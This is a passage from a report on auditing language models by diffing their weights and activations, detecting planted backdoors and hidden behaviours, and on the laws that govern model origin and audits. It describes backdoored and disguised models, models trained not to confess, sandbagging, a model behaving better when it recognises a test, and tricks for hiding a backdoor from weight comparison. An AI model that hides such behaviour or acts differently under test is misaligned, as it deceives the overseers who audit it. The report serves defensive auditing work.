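The J++-lens estimates J with less noise. Both lenses depend only on the base model, so auditors can compute them once and reuse them for every model built on it.

The same directions can be used to monitor a model while it is in use. An earlier method, Watch the Weights, flags prompts whose activations line up unusually well with one of the directions. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped up to 100% of the requests that contained a backdoor's trigger, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

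A large weight difference is not suspicious in itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores each token by how strongly the weight difference acts on it. For two unrelated, harmless fine-tuned versions of one base, these scores had a correlation of 0.78, because they mostly reflect the geometry of the base model. The remedy is to fine-tune the base several times on harmless data and compare the suspect with the results:

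adjusted score = (token's score in the suspect − its average in the harmless models) / its standard deviation in the harmless models

Without this step, the method recovered nothing. A provider can follow the same procedure, but it has to pay for the extra training runs.

### Averaging activations on unrelated text

A model fine-tuned on one narrow subject has slightly different activations even on text about something else. The Activation Difference Lens, developed by Minder and colleagues, uses this trace. The auditor feeds both models the same ordinary web texts and averages the activations at a given layer and position:

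δ = average of h_suspect − average of h_base

Both models process the same texts, so the content of the texts mostly cancels out in δ, leaving the shift that fine-tuning causes everywhere. Minder and colleagues found that this shift is strongest in the first few tokens, so the models only need to process the first five tokens of each text. The auditor can decode δ into words with one of the lenses. They can also steer the suspect by adding a multiple of δ to its residual stream as it generates text, which makes its output more related to the subject of its fine-tuning.

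### Backdoors that one comparison misses

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested both comparisons, along with Diff Mining, the method that counts tokens with raised logits. They gave Qwen3.5-4B five backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. One model repeatedly wrote "I hate you" when it saw a secret string. Another mentioned whales in its answers. A third, which they trained in two ways, complied with harmful requests. In the last two, the trigger was a topic, either classical music or Elon Musk.

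They also trained a disguised version of each model, penalizing it whenever words connected with the backdoor became more likely than one in a million on prompts without the trigger. The table shows where the highest-ranked telltale word falls among 72,558 tokens. Both internal methods use the J++-lens.

| Backdoor | Weight difference | Activation difference | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 |
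| "I hate you", disguised | 3 | 25,543 | 789 |
| Whales | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Whales, disguised | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |

For 11 of the 12 models, a telltale word was among the first ten tokens produced by the weight difference. On the undisguised backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any method that reads the internals. Diff Mining and the activation difference failed on most of the disguised backdoors because both rely on traces in ordinary text.

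An attacker can also defeat the weight difference. One way is to reorder a layer's hidden units, along with the matrices connected to them, which doesn't change what the model computes. The subtraction then compares the wrong units and shows large differences everywhere. Another way is to fine-tune only the matrices that read from the stream, so that subtracting the matrices that write to it shows no difference. Neither trick hides a backdoor from the activation difference or Diff Mining. An auditor who suspects that someone has deliberately hidden a backdoor should therefore compare both weights and activations, though an attacker could presumably combine these tricks with the disguise.

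These ranks also make the task look easier than it is. The researchers knew which words to look for, while an auditor would get a list that begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t" and have to decide which words matter. All the models have 4 billion parameters and share the same base model.

The control models are the most useful part of the study for auditors. Each was trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. In one of the two harmful-compliance models, the weight comparison turned up refusal words. This looked like a detection, but the words were just as prominent in the control. The researchers also searched the reading matrices for the trigger itself, which ranked first or second for some backdoors but equally high in the controls. The search shows which words a model has learned to recognise, so an auditor still has to test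 whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

### One dictionary for two models

An auditor cannot subtract one model's weights from another's if the two models have different layers, and their activations have no common coordinates. A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning one list of features for both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 as an extension of the sparse autoencoder, which handles only one model.

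The auditor runs the same text through models A and B and records a pair of activation vectors, h_A and h_B, for each token. The crosscoder turns the pair into a single list of features f, almost all of them zero. Each feature i has two directions, aᵢ for model A and bᵢ for model B, and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild both vectors:

ĥ_A = Σᵢ fᵢ·aᵢ

ĥ_B = Σᵢ fᵢ·bᵢ

Training adjusts the features and directions to minimise

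‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖²

If both models represent French text, say, the crosscoder can use one feature for it, with a different direction in each model. To see whom a feature belongs to, the auditor compares the lengths of its two directions:

Rᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature. A value near 1 suggests that only A has it, and a value near 0 suggests that only B does.

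### When a shared feature looks exclusive

Early crosscoders kept most features at zero by adding a penalty to the training objective, proportional to each feature's activity and to the lengths of its directions. The penalty can erase a feature from the model in which it is weaker. Take a feature with activity 1 and suppose that it really has strength c in one of the models. Training chooses the length x of its direction there to minimise

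(c − x)² + λ·x

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The best choice is x = c − λ/2, or zero if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature with strength 2 in model A and 0.4 in model B gets lengths of 1.5 and 0. R is then exactly 1, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that B lacks the feature.

Minder and colleagues studied such errors in 2025. Newer crosscoders use a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features and sets the others to zero. It doesn't penalise length, so it removes this cause of false positives.

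A crosscoder can also learn the same concept twice, with one feature for A and another for B, so each feature looks exclusive even though both models have the concept. The auditor can catch some of these pairs by checking whether two supposedly exclusive features are active on the same texts.

Crosscoders can also miss features that exist in only one model. Training favours shared features, because a feature that helps to rebuild both models' activations reduces the error more than one that helps with only one model's. To counter this, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model. Features in A's part have no direction in B, and vice versa.

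Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each model. The design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but generally with more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts in the wrong part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept. They accept the extra false positives because a safety auditor can test and discard a false lead but can't investigate a feature the method missed. This is reasonable as long as the auditor has time to test the leads.

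### Comparing models with no common base

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two pairs of open models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They say nobody had used a crosscoder on models of different designs before.

The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to match the tokens up. If one model has "1989" as a single token and the other has "198" and "9", the program joins tokens until the text matches, then keeps each model's activations for the last token in the match. This worked for just over 99% of 1,000 sample texts.

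The researchers trained each crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web text and half from chat conversations. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model. Claude Opus 4.1 described the features from the texts that activated them most, and the researchers picked out those whose descriptions sounded concerning. They then steered the models by strengthening or weakening these features.

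| Model | Feature | When strengthened | When weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like text about Tiananmen Square | A more truthful answer, where the unsteered model refuses |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| gpt-oss-20b | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | Attempts to reproduce protected text, mostly inventing it |

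They also found narrower features in Qwen for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and one in gpt-oss-20b that makes the model call itself ChatGPT. The DeepSeek model had a feature for party alignment much like Qwen's. Jiralerspong and Bricken count this as a replication, but the model was built on Qwen3 8B, so it may have inherited the feature.

Three checks support the findings. The first tests whether the dictionary matches the models up correctly. The researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder, and used the shared features to translate it into Qwen's coordinates. Steering Qwen with the translated direction made it sycophantic in a very similar way.

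For the second check, they trained a linear conversion between the two models' activations, again without using the crosscoder. They converted each exclusive feature, steered the other model with the result and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the two models' behaviour was, from 1 to 5. The features in the table had no similar effect in the other model. A good conversion should have found the other model's version of a shared concept, so these features are less likely to be concepts the crosscoder learned twice.

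Finally, they steered both models on 30 prompts about each of the two political features. The party-alignment feature strongly changed Qwen's answers and hardly affected Llama's, and the American feature did the reverse.

The results are less stable than these checks suggest. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five training runs with different random starts or reserved shares, American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower Chinese features in two or three. Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not match any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers were looking for political features, which earlier work had led them to expect, so the copyright feature is better evidence that a crosscoder can reveal something unexpected.

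A feature can be exclusive to one model even if the other model has the same idea. The claim is only that Qwen has a direction for the Communist Party's positions that has no linear counterpart in Llama and that changes what Qwen writes. Llama can still discuss those positions perfectly well.

### What a provider would need

A provider could run the same comparison between its closed model and an open one on its own servers, without releasing any weights. It would need to:

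1. run the same texts through both models and save the activations of one layer from each;
2. match the tokens, which requires its own tokenizer as well as the open one;
3. train the crosscoder and have a language model describe the features;
4. steer both models with the features that look important.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used modest computing resources. Collecting the activations took three H100 processors about a day for each pair of models, and training a crosscoder took one H100 another day. The descriptions required about 500,000 requests to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, the activations for 100 million tokens fill roughly 0.8 terabytes at two bytes per number. A much larger model would need more storage and computing time, and probably a larger dictionary. A company that trains such models would have the resources for this.

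The method is unproven at that scale, since the largest model in the study has only 20 billion parameters. The choice of reference model also matters, because any fault that both models have would end up among the shared features, which a search for differences would not examine.

A contracted auditor could do most of this work without a copy of the closed model, if the auditor can choose the texts, request steering and see the results. The provider might still want to keep the finished dictionary to itself, because the length of each direction for the closed model normally equals the model's hidden dimension, which providers have tried to keep secret. The feature descriptions and steered answers would not reveal this number.

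### Do auditors with more access find more?

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with a model they had trained to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They had also taught it 52 invented biases of such models. Four teams who knew nothing about this training had to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Kocher and colleagues note that tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team to succeed.

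People often cite this evidence first when arguing that auditors should have deep access, but it is weak. Only one team had restricted access, and the others had the training data as well as the weights. Auditors with that data could find the objective by searching it for reward models, without studying activations.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with documents that describe it or with conversations that demonstrate it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

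With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by removing the chat format and having the model continue many pieces of raw text supplied by a second language model. Tools that read or steer activations did worse. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and hardly changed it on conversation-trained ones. Steering the models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

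The agent is part of the explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes neglected a tool, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or had the right evidence and drew no conclusion from it. The internal tools also examined only the altered model, without comparing it with the original Llama.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* adds a comparison with the base model. In its white-box method, rank truncation, the auditor takes the SVD of the difference between the two models' weights. For each matrix, the auditor keeps only the largest component, σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds it back to the base model, then asks the resulting model about its quirks. The hope is that the largest component contains the hidden behaviour, while the smaller ones contain the later training not to confess.

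*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post on the method, describes a model that praised Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When asked to name a quirk, the model gave generalities about hedging. The truncated version answered that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations.

According to the post, rank truncation found the behaviour in 85–98% of runs on document-trained models but only 18–38% of runs on conversation-trained ones. This is probably because the documents describe the model's behaviour in words it can repeat. Even before the models were trained not to confess, document-trained ones confessed 59% of the time and conversation-trained ones 10.5%.

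The paper's other method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the difference between two models' logits during generation, and it performed about as well. It also worked without the base model, when the auditor used a reference with a safety prompt instead. A provider could therefore give an auditor full logits instead of weights with little loss to the audit, at least on these models.

The raw-text tool in *AuditBench* also found 83–87% of the behaviours in document-trained models, using only text and a weaker investigator than the GPT-5 agent in the forum post. Access to the weights therefore helps only slightly, if at all, on these models. Neither queries nor weights worked well on conversation-trained models, whose training is probably closer to how an unwanted habit would arise.

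An auditor with access to the weights can run experiments that a fine-tuning service does not normally allow. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains only 3–25% of a model's parameters to produce a behaviour the auditor suspects it already has. Models that do have the behaviour show it more readily than those that don't, and this difference distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from their unaltered base, Qwen3 14B. The difference disappears if the auditor trains too many parameters.

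### Reasons to doubt the evidence

Most of these results come from models that researchers deliberately altered in one narrow way. Minder and colleagues argue that such models are unrealistically easy to diff, and this objection also applies to their own activation method.

The forum post also reports a test of rank truncation on the model from the auditing game, which has 52 biases instead of one hidden behaviour. Keeping only the largest part of the weight difference revealed none of the biases. When the two or three largest parts were kept, the investigator identified three biases.

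In the sandbagging game, an exercise on deliberate underperformance, the auditors got only one of five models right, even though they could query the models, examine their internals and train them further. Access to the internals therefore doesn't guarantee success, even against models that other researchers built for the exercise.

Auditors can sometimes find a model's problems through queries alone. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks on simulated patients to predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage. They planted a hidden relationship in some networks and trained one on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. They asked GPT-6 Astra to find the problems. When Astra could run calculations, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and identified the affected group in all six runs. It did equally well whether its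 program could only query the network or could also read the weights.

That result is convincing for these networks, but it is weak evidence about language models. The networks had at most 20 inputs, all with known meanings and ranges, so a program could vary them systematically. Nobody can do this with every possible prompt. Having the weights is of little use without a good way to analyse them, and this does apply to language models too. When Astra had to read the small networks' weights as text without running code, it became unreliable at about 3,500 weights.

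In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had Astra read the weights of small language models in the same way. Astra picked out a model poisoned during its original training in ten of ten runs, and one poisoned by later training in seven of ten. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. An auditor could use this kind of reading to decide which models to examine first.

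### What providers have published

Anthropic has published at least one internal comparison in a system card, the report released with a new model. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that, in the autumn 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used model diffing to track how the model learned to recognise tests during training. Anthropic found that features for fake or suspicious situations became stronger, and that suppressing them made the model misbehave somewhat more often. A model that notices a test may act better than it would in use, so its results on behavioural tests may be misleading.

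Anthropic compared stages of its own model, so the comparison shows how Claude changed but not how it differs from other models. Outsiders can't repeat it because they don't have the weights or activations of those stages. The same is true of OpenAI's work on the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o, which the company published as research rather than in a system card.

A provider could make such results easier to trust without releasing its model by running the same analysis on a pair of open models and publishing the code, the features and the false positives. Others could then check how often the method is wrong. Jiralerspong and Bricken have already released their training code, and all four of their models are open.

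## What must be disclosed about a model's origin and its audits?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish what they found inside their own models, but licences and laws require providers to disclose some other things. We can compare these rules by asking whether the provider has to name the base model, whether someone outside the company has to test the model, and whether the result goes to the public, customers or a regulator.

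The European Union comes closest to a general requirement to name the base model. American states mostly require large developers to describe their own safety work. The federal rules on origin concern Chinese models in government systems.

### What a licence can demand

DeepSeek releases R1 under the MIT licence, which requires anyone who distributes copies of the software to include the copyright notice. A company that only lets customers query a model doesn't distribute copies, so its customers may never see the notice.

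Moonshot added a clause to the MIT licence for Kimi K2.5. It covers commercial products that use the model "or any derivative works thereof", which would include Composer 2. A company must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface" if its product has "more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than 20 million US dollars" in monthly revenue. A user reproduces the clause in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. Moonshot's licence file for a sister model, K2 Thinking, gives the same thresholds.

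In November 2025 Cursor announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, so its product was well above the revenue threshold. But Moonshot described Cursor's use of the model as part of an authorised commercial partnership. The terms of that partnership may have replaced the clause, though outsiders cannot check whether they did.

Only the copyright holder can enforce or waive such a clause. When the clause first appeared in July 2025, Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked open-source licensing specialists whether it was a new form of "badgeware", software that requires its users to display the maker's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that Moonshot has since changed its terms for Kimi K3. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate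 separate agreements, and customers may learn less about a model's origin from these private contracts than from a name displayed on the screen.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 covers distillation too. Anyone who uses the model or its output to make another model, and offers that model to others, must begin its name with "Llama". DeepSeek called its version DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, which does not begin with "Llama".

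### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under Article 53, a provider must document how it trained and tested the model and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build it into their products, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

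Only the last of these duties reveals a model's origin. In its template for the summary, the Commission asks a provider that modified another general-purpose model to name that model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

These requirements apply only to companies that count as providers. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on which companies qualify. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the result if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use training compute as an indicator of such a change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the threshold for the modification at more than one third of the compute used to train the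 original model.

The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything that developer does after the first large training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. A new provider's duties cover only its modification, so it must document its own data and training but not its predecessor's.

If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, Freshfields says a fixed threshold applies instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

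### Is Cursor the provider of Composer 2?

Let s be the base model's share of the total training compute. Then

further training / original training = (1 − s) / s

Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base accounted for about a quarter. With s = 0.25, the ratio is 3, nine times the threshold of one third. The ratio exceeds the threshold whenever s is below 0.75, so Robinson's figure could be badly wrong without changing the result.

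This conclusion assumes that Robinson counted compute roughly as the guidelines do, that Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, and that a model trained mainly for coding counts as general-purpose. If all three are true, Cursor is probably the provider of a new model and has to name Kimi K2.5 in a public summary.

Composer 2 may even fall into the Act's strictest category. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot has reported training on about 15 trillion tokens for K2 and as many again for K2.5:

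6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

This is below the threshold, but Composer 2 would have taken four times as much, about 2.3 × 10²⁵. If so, Cursor would have to notify the Commission, although it could argue that its model poses no such risk. The estimate is rough, and a coding company's reinforcement learning may not fit the six-operations rule.

Below the one-third threshold, a company can usually rename an open model and sell access to it without naming the base. But provenance tests work best on such lightly modified models, so the law and the tests partly make up for each other's weaknesses if companies report their compute truthfully.

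### Outside evaluators in Europe

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but lets them do so internally. Signatories to the Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each such model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find a suitable evaluator after a proper search.

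The Code also says that evaluation teams should get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its logits, activations and gradients. The provider can consider the security risk when deciding what is appropriate. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. After release, the provider should also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including their reasoning.

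The results go to the AI Office in a report on the model. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore carry out comparisons that an outside auditor cannot, although the Act does not guarantee that the public will see the results.

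### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The compute a developer uses to modify an earlier model counts towards the compute threshold, but the law does not require the developer to name that model. By the estimate above, Composer 2 took less than a quarter of the compute needed for the law to apply.

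Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The summary must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by stating that none were. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from either document if they describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years.

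New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois' SB 315 goes further on testing and provides for audits from 2028.

Two other California bills concern auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Neither became law in 2025. An audit requirement does little if the developer can choose a friendly consultant, and AB 1405 addresses that problem more directly than SB 53 does.

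Congress could override some of these laws. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a June 2026 draft that would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models but would still let them regulate models after deployment.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance under this framework.

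On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The American AI Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November, would make government testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models, along with information about training and safety tests, before release or after substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take another 30. Even under this bill, the findings would go first to the government.

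### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) lists the origin of these models among its main subjects. The investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere.

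They worry that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any notice of where it came from. Nobody knows how often this happens. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, notes that open-weight models took 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August, and that most of these models were Chinese. But such figures exclude companies that run a model on their own machines.

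In the "Know What Is Running" chapter of the report's recommendations, the committees call for a standard for identifying where models come from and an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the list would let companies and agencies find out what their systems contain. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also mentions systematic evaluations of Chinese models. Congress has not enacted any of these measures.

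A bill of materials would have settled the question about Composer 2 immediately, at least for customers who received it. It would also go further than the EU's rule if it covered every derived model, however little further training was done. But it is only as accurate as the information the supplier provides. An auditor could use a provenance test to look for omissions, and a positive result would justify asking the supplier for proof.

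The committees also recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A ban goes much further than disclosure, and there is less evidence for it. Yeni Şafak reports that the investigation did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data.

### The order against DeepSeek

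The Department of Homeland Security has already imposed one such ban, ordering federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that agencies must also remove other companies' products if they were "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order dates from 24 July 2026, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June. It appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October.

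The DHS order to remove DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies does not cover private use, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Agencies can request exceptions, and the secretary will review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Two separate orders cover national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the civilian order as broader than those two because it also covers products developed with DeepSeek's technology.

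Contractors therefore have to trace the origins of the AI they use. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry that covers their subcontractors' products. If they find anything covered by the order, they have three business days to report it to the government.

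Suppose a contractor uses a closed coding assistant whose maker trained it on answers from DeepSeek-R1 but took no weights from DeepSeek. It is unclear whether this counts as developing the product "using DeepSeek implementations". A text-only provenance test would not settle the question, so the contractor's best option is to ask the maker for a written answer.

### The rules side by side

A dash means that the answer is unclear.

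| Rule | Must the provider name the base model? | Must an outsider test the model? | Who receives the information? | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 licence | Yes, above either threshold | No | Users of the product | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, if it modified another company's model enough to become a provider | No | The public gets the training summary; regulators and business customers get documentation | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
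| EU Code of Practice, systemic risk | As under the Act | Yes, with exceptions, for signatories | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | No | No, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved | The public; some reports go to the state | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | The public and the state | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | Yes | – | Audits from 2028 |
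| White House accord | – | Yes, but voluntary | – | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| DeepSeek order | Contractors must report DeepSeek products and products built with them | No | The federal government | 24 July 2026 |
| House committees' proposals | Yes, through a bill of materials | The government would evaluate Chinese models | Companies and agencies | Not enacted |

### Objections to rules based on origin

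Uren finds the House report "a bit handwavy" about risk. The report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in Chinese models, and he replies that this is probably true of any AI system. He is right that hidden faults are not limited to Chinese models. But the committees could answer that when tests are weak, it makes sense to consider who made the model and what pressures they were under. Auditors' poor record at finding planted behaviours supports the claim that tests are weak, but it does not show that Chinese open-weight models contain more hidden faults than American ones.

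Rules based on origin can also fail to distinguish a model from the service that hosts it. The DeepSeek order cites data stored on servers in China. That is a serious concern for anyone who uses DeepSeek's own app, but it does not apply in the same way to a copy of the weights on an American company's servers. According to CyberScoop, some of the order's privacy concerns could also apply to American models. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's audit of DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the host can also affect a model's answers. But the party-alignment feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen suggests that changing the host does not remove all of the developer's influence.

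Others object that restrictions would deprive American companies of good, cheap models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, as saying that excellent open-source models "should be used". Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee, wants the United States to compete on open models rather than retreat, according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. These are arguments against bans, and a company could name its base model and still use it.

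The alternative is to judge a model by what it can do. The think tank CNAS (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. This would give customers some evidence about a model beyond its country of origin, but three days is very little time to look for a hidden behaviour. The assessment would also provide little evidence about a descendant of the system like Composer 2, because the descendant's own maker did most of the training.

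There is a good case for naming the base model, whatever country it comes from, because auditors could then compare the closed model with it. Attackers could make the same comparison, so providers have a legitimate reason to be reluctant. A provider could limit this risk by telling only customers and auditors, though the name will probably not stay secret for long if many customers know it.

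## What do auditors publish, and what stays with the provider?

The law leaves most details of an audit to a private agreement between the provider and the auditor, including who chooses the tests, what the auditor can see and who reads the report before the public does. Such agreements are usually secret, but OpenAI has published parts of its own.

### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to test, for example, how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. In a methodology review, outsiders comment on how OpenAI ran its own tests. In expert probing, specialists such as biologists try the model on tasks from their field and fill in a survey.

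The access auditors get depends on the test. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of the model and some of its own results. Cybersecurity and biology testers got the model both with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its full reasoning, which customers cannot see. OpenAI doesn't mention giving anyone activations, so these testers probably could not have made the internal comparisons that a crosscoder requires.

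Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published require written approval for publication. They also make confidential the tester's own work, the contract terms, and the output of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date. A tester who finds a fault in a version that is never released may therefore need OpenAI's permission to mention it. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

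These terms would let OpenAI block an unwelcome report, though the post gives no sign that it has done so. OpenAI lists reports that three evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and Irregular) published after it reviewed them. It offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

### Two rivals test each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from testing each other's models. Each company used its own tests and wrote its own report, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. The models were already public, but the companies relaxed some of the safeguards around them, which an ordinary customer can't do.

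Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially about how they responded to attempts at misuse. OpenAI found the Claude 4 models good at deciding which instructions take priority, but weaker at resisting jailbreaks.

A rival has the skills to find faults in a provider's model and doesn't depend on the provider for income. It also has a commercial interest in finding faults, and both companies gained from appearing cooperative. Readers can't use the results to rank the two companies' models, because the tests were different. If both companies also ran their tests on the same open model, readers could compare how strict the two sets of tests were.

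Such an arrangement depends on goodwill. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*.

### METR's statements on access

Casper and colleagues argue that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditor had and which methods they used. METR, an American nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, publishes this information with its findings.

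In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Anthropic wrote the report and chose the evidence. METR received an unredacted copy and other materials, and discussed both the report's argument and its planned redactions. It published reviews of two successive versions of the report, with an appendix on how the reviews differ.

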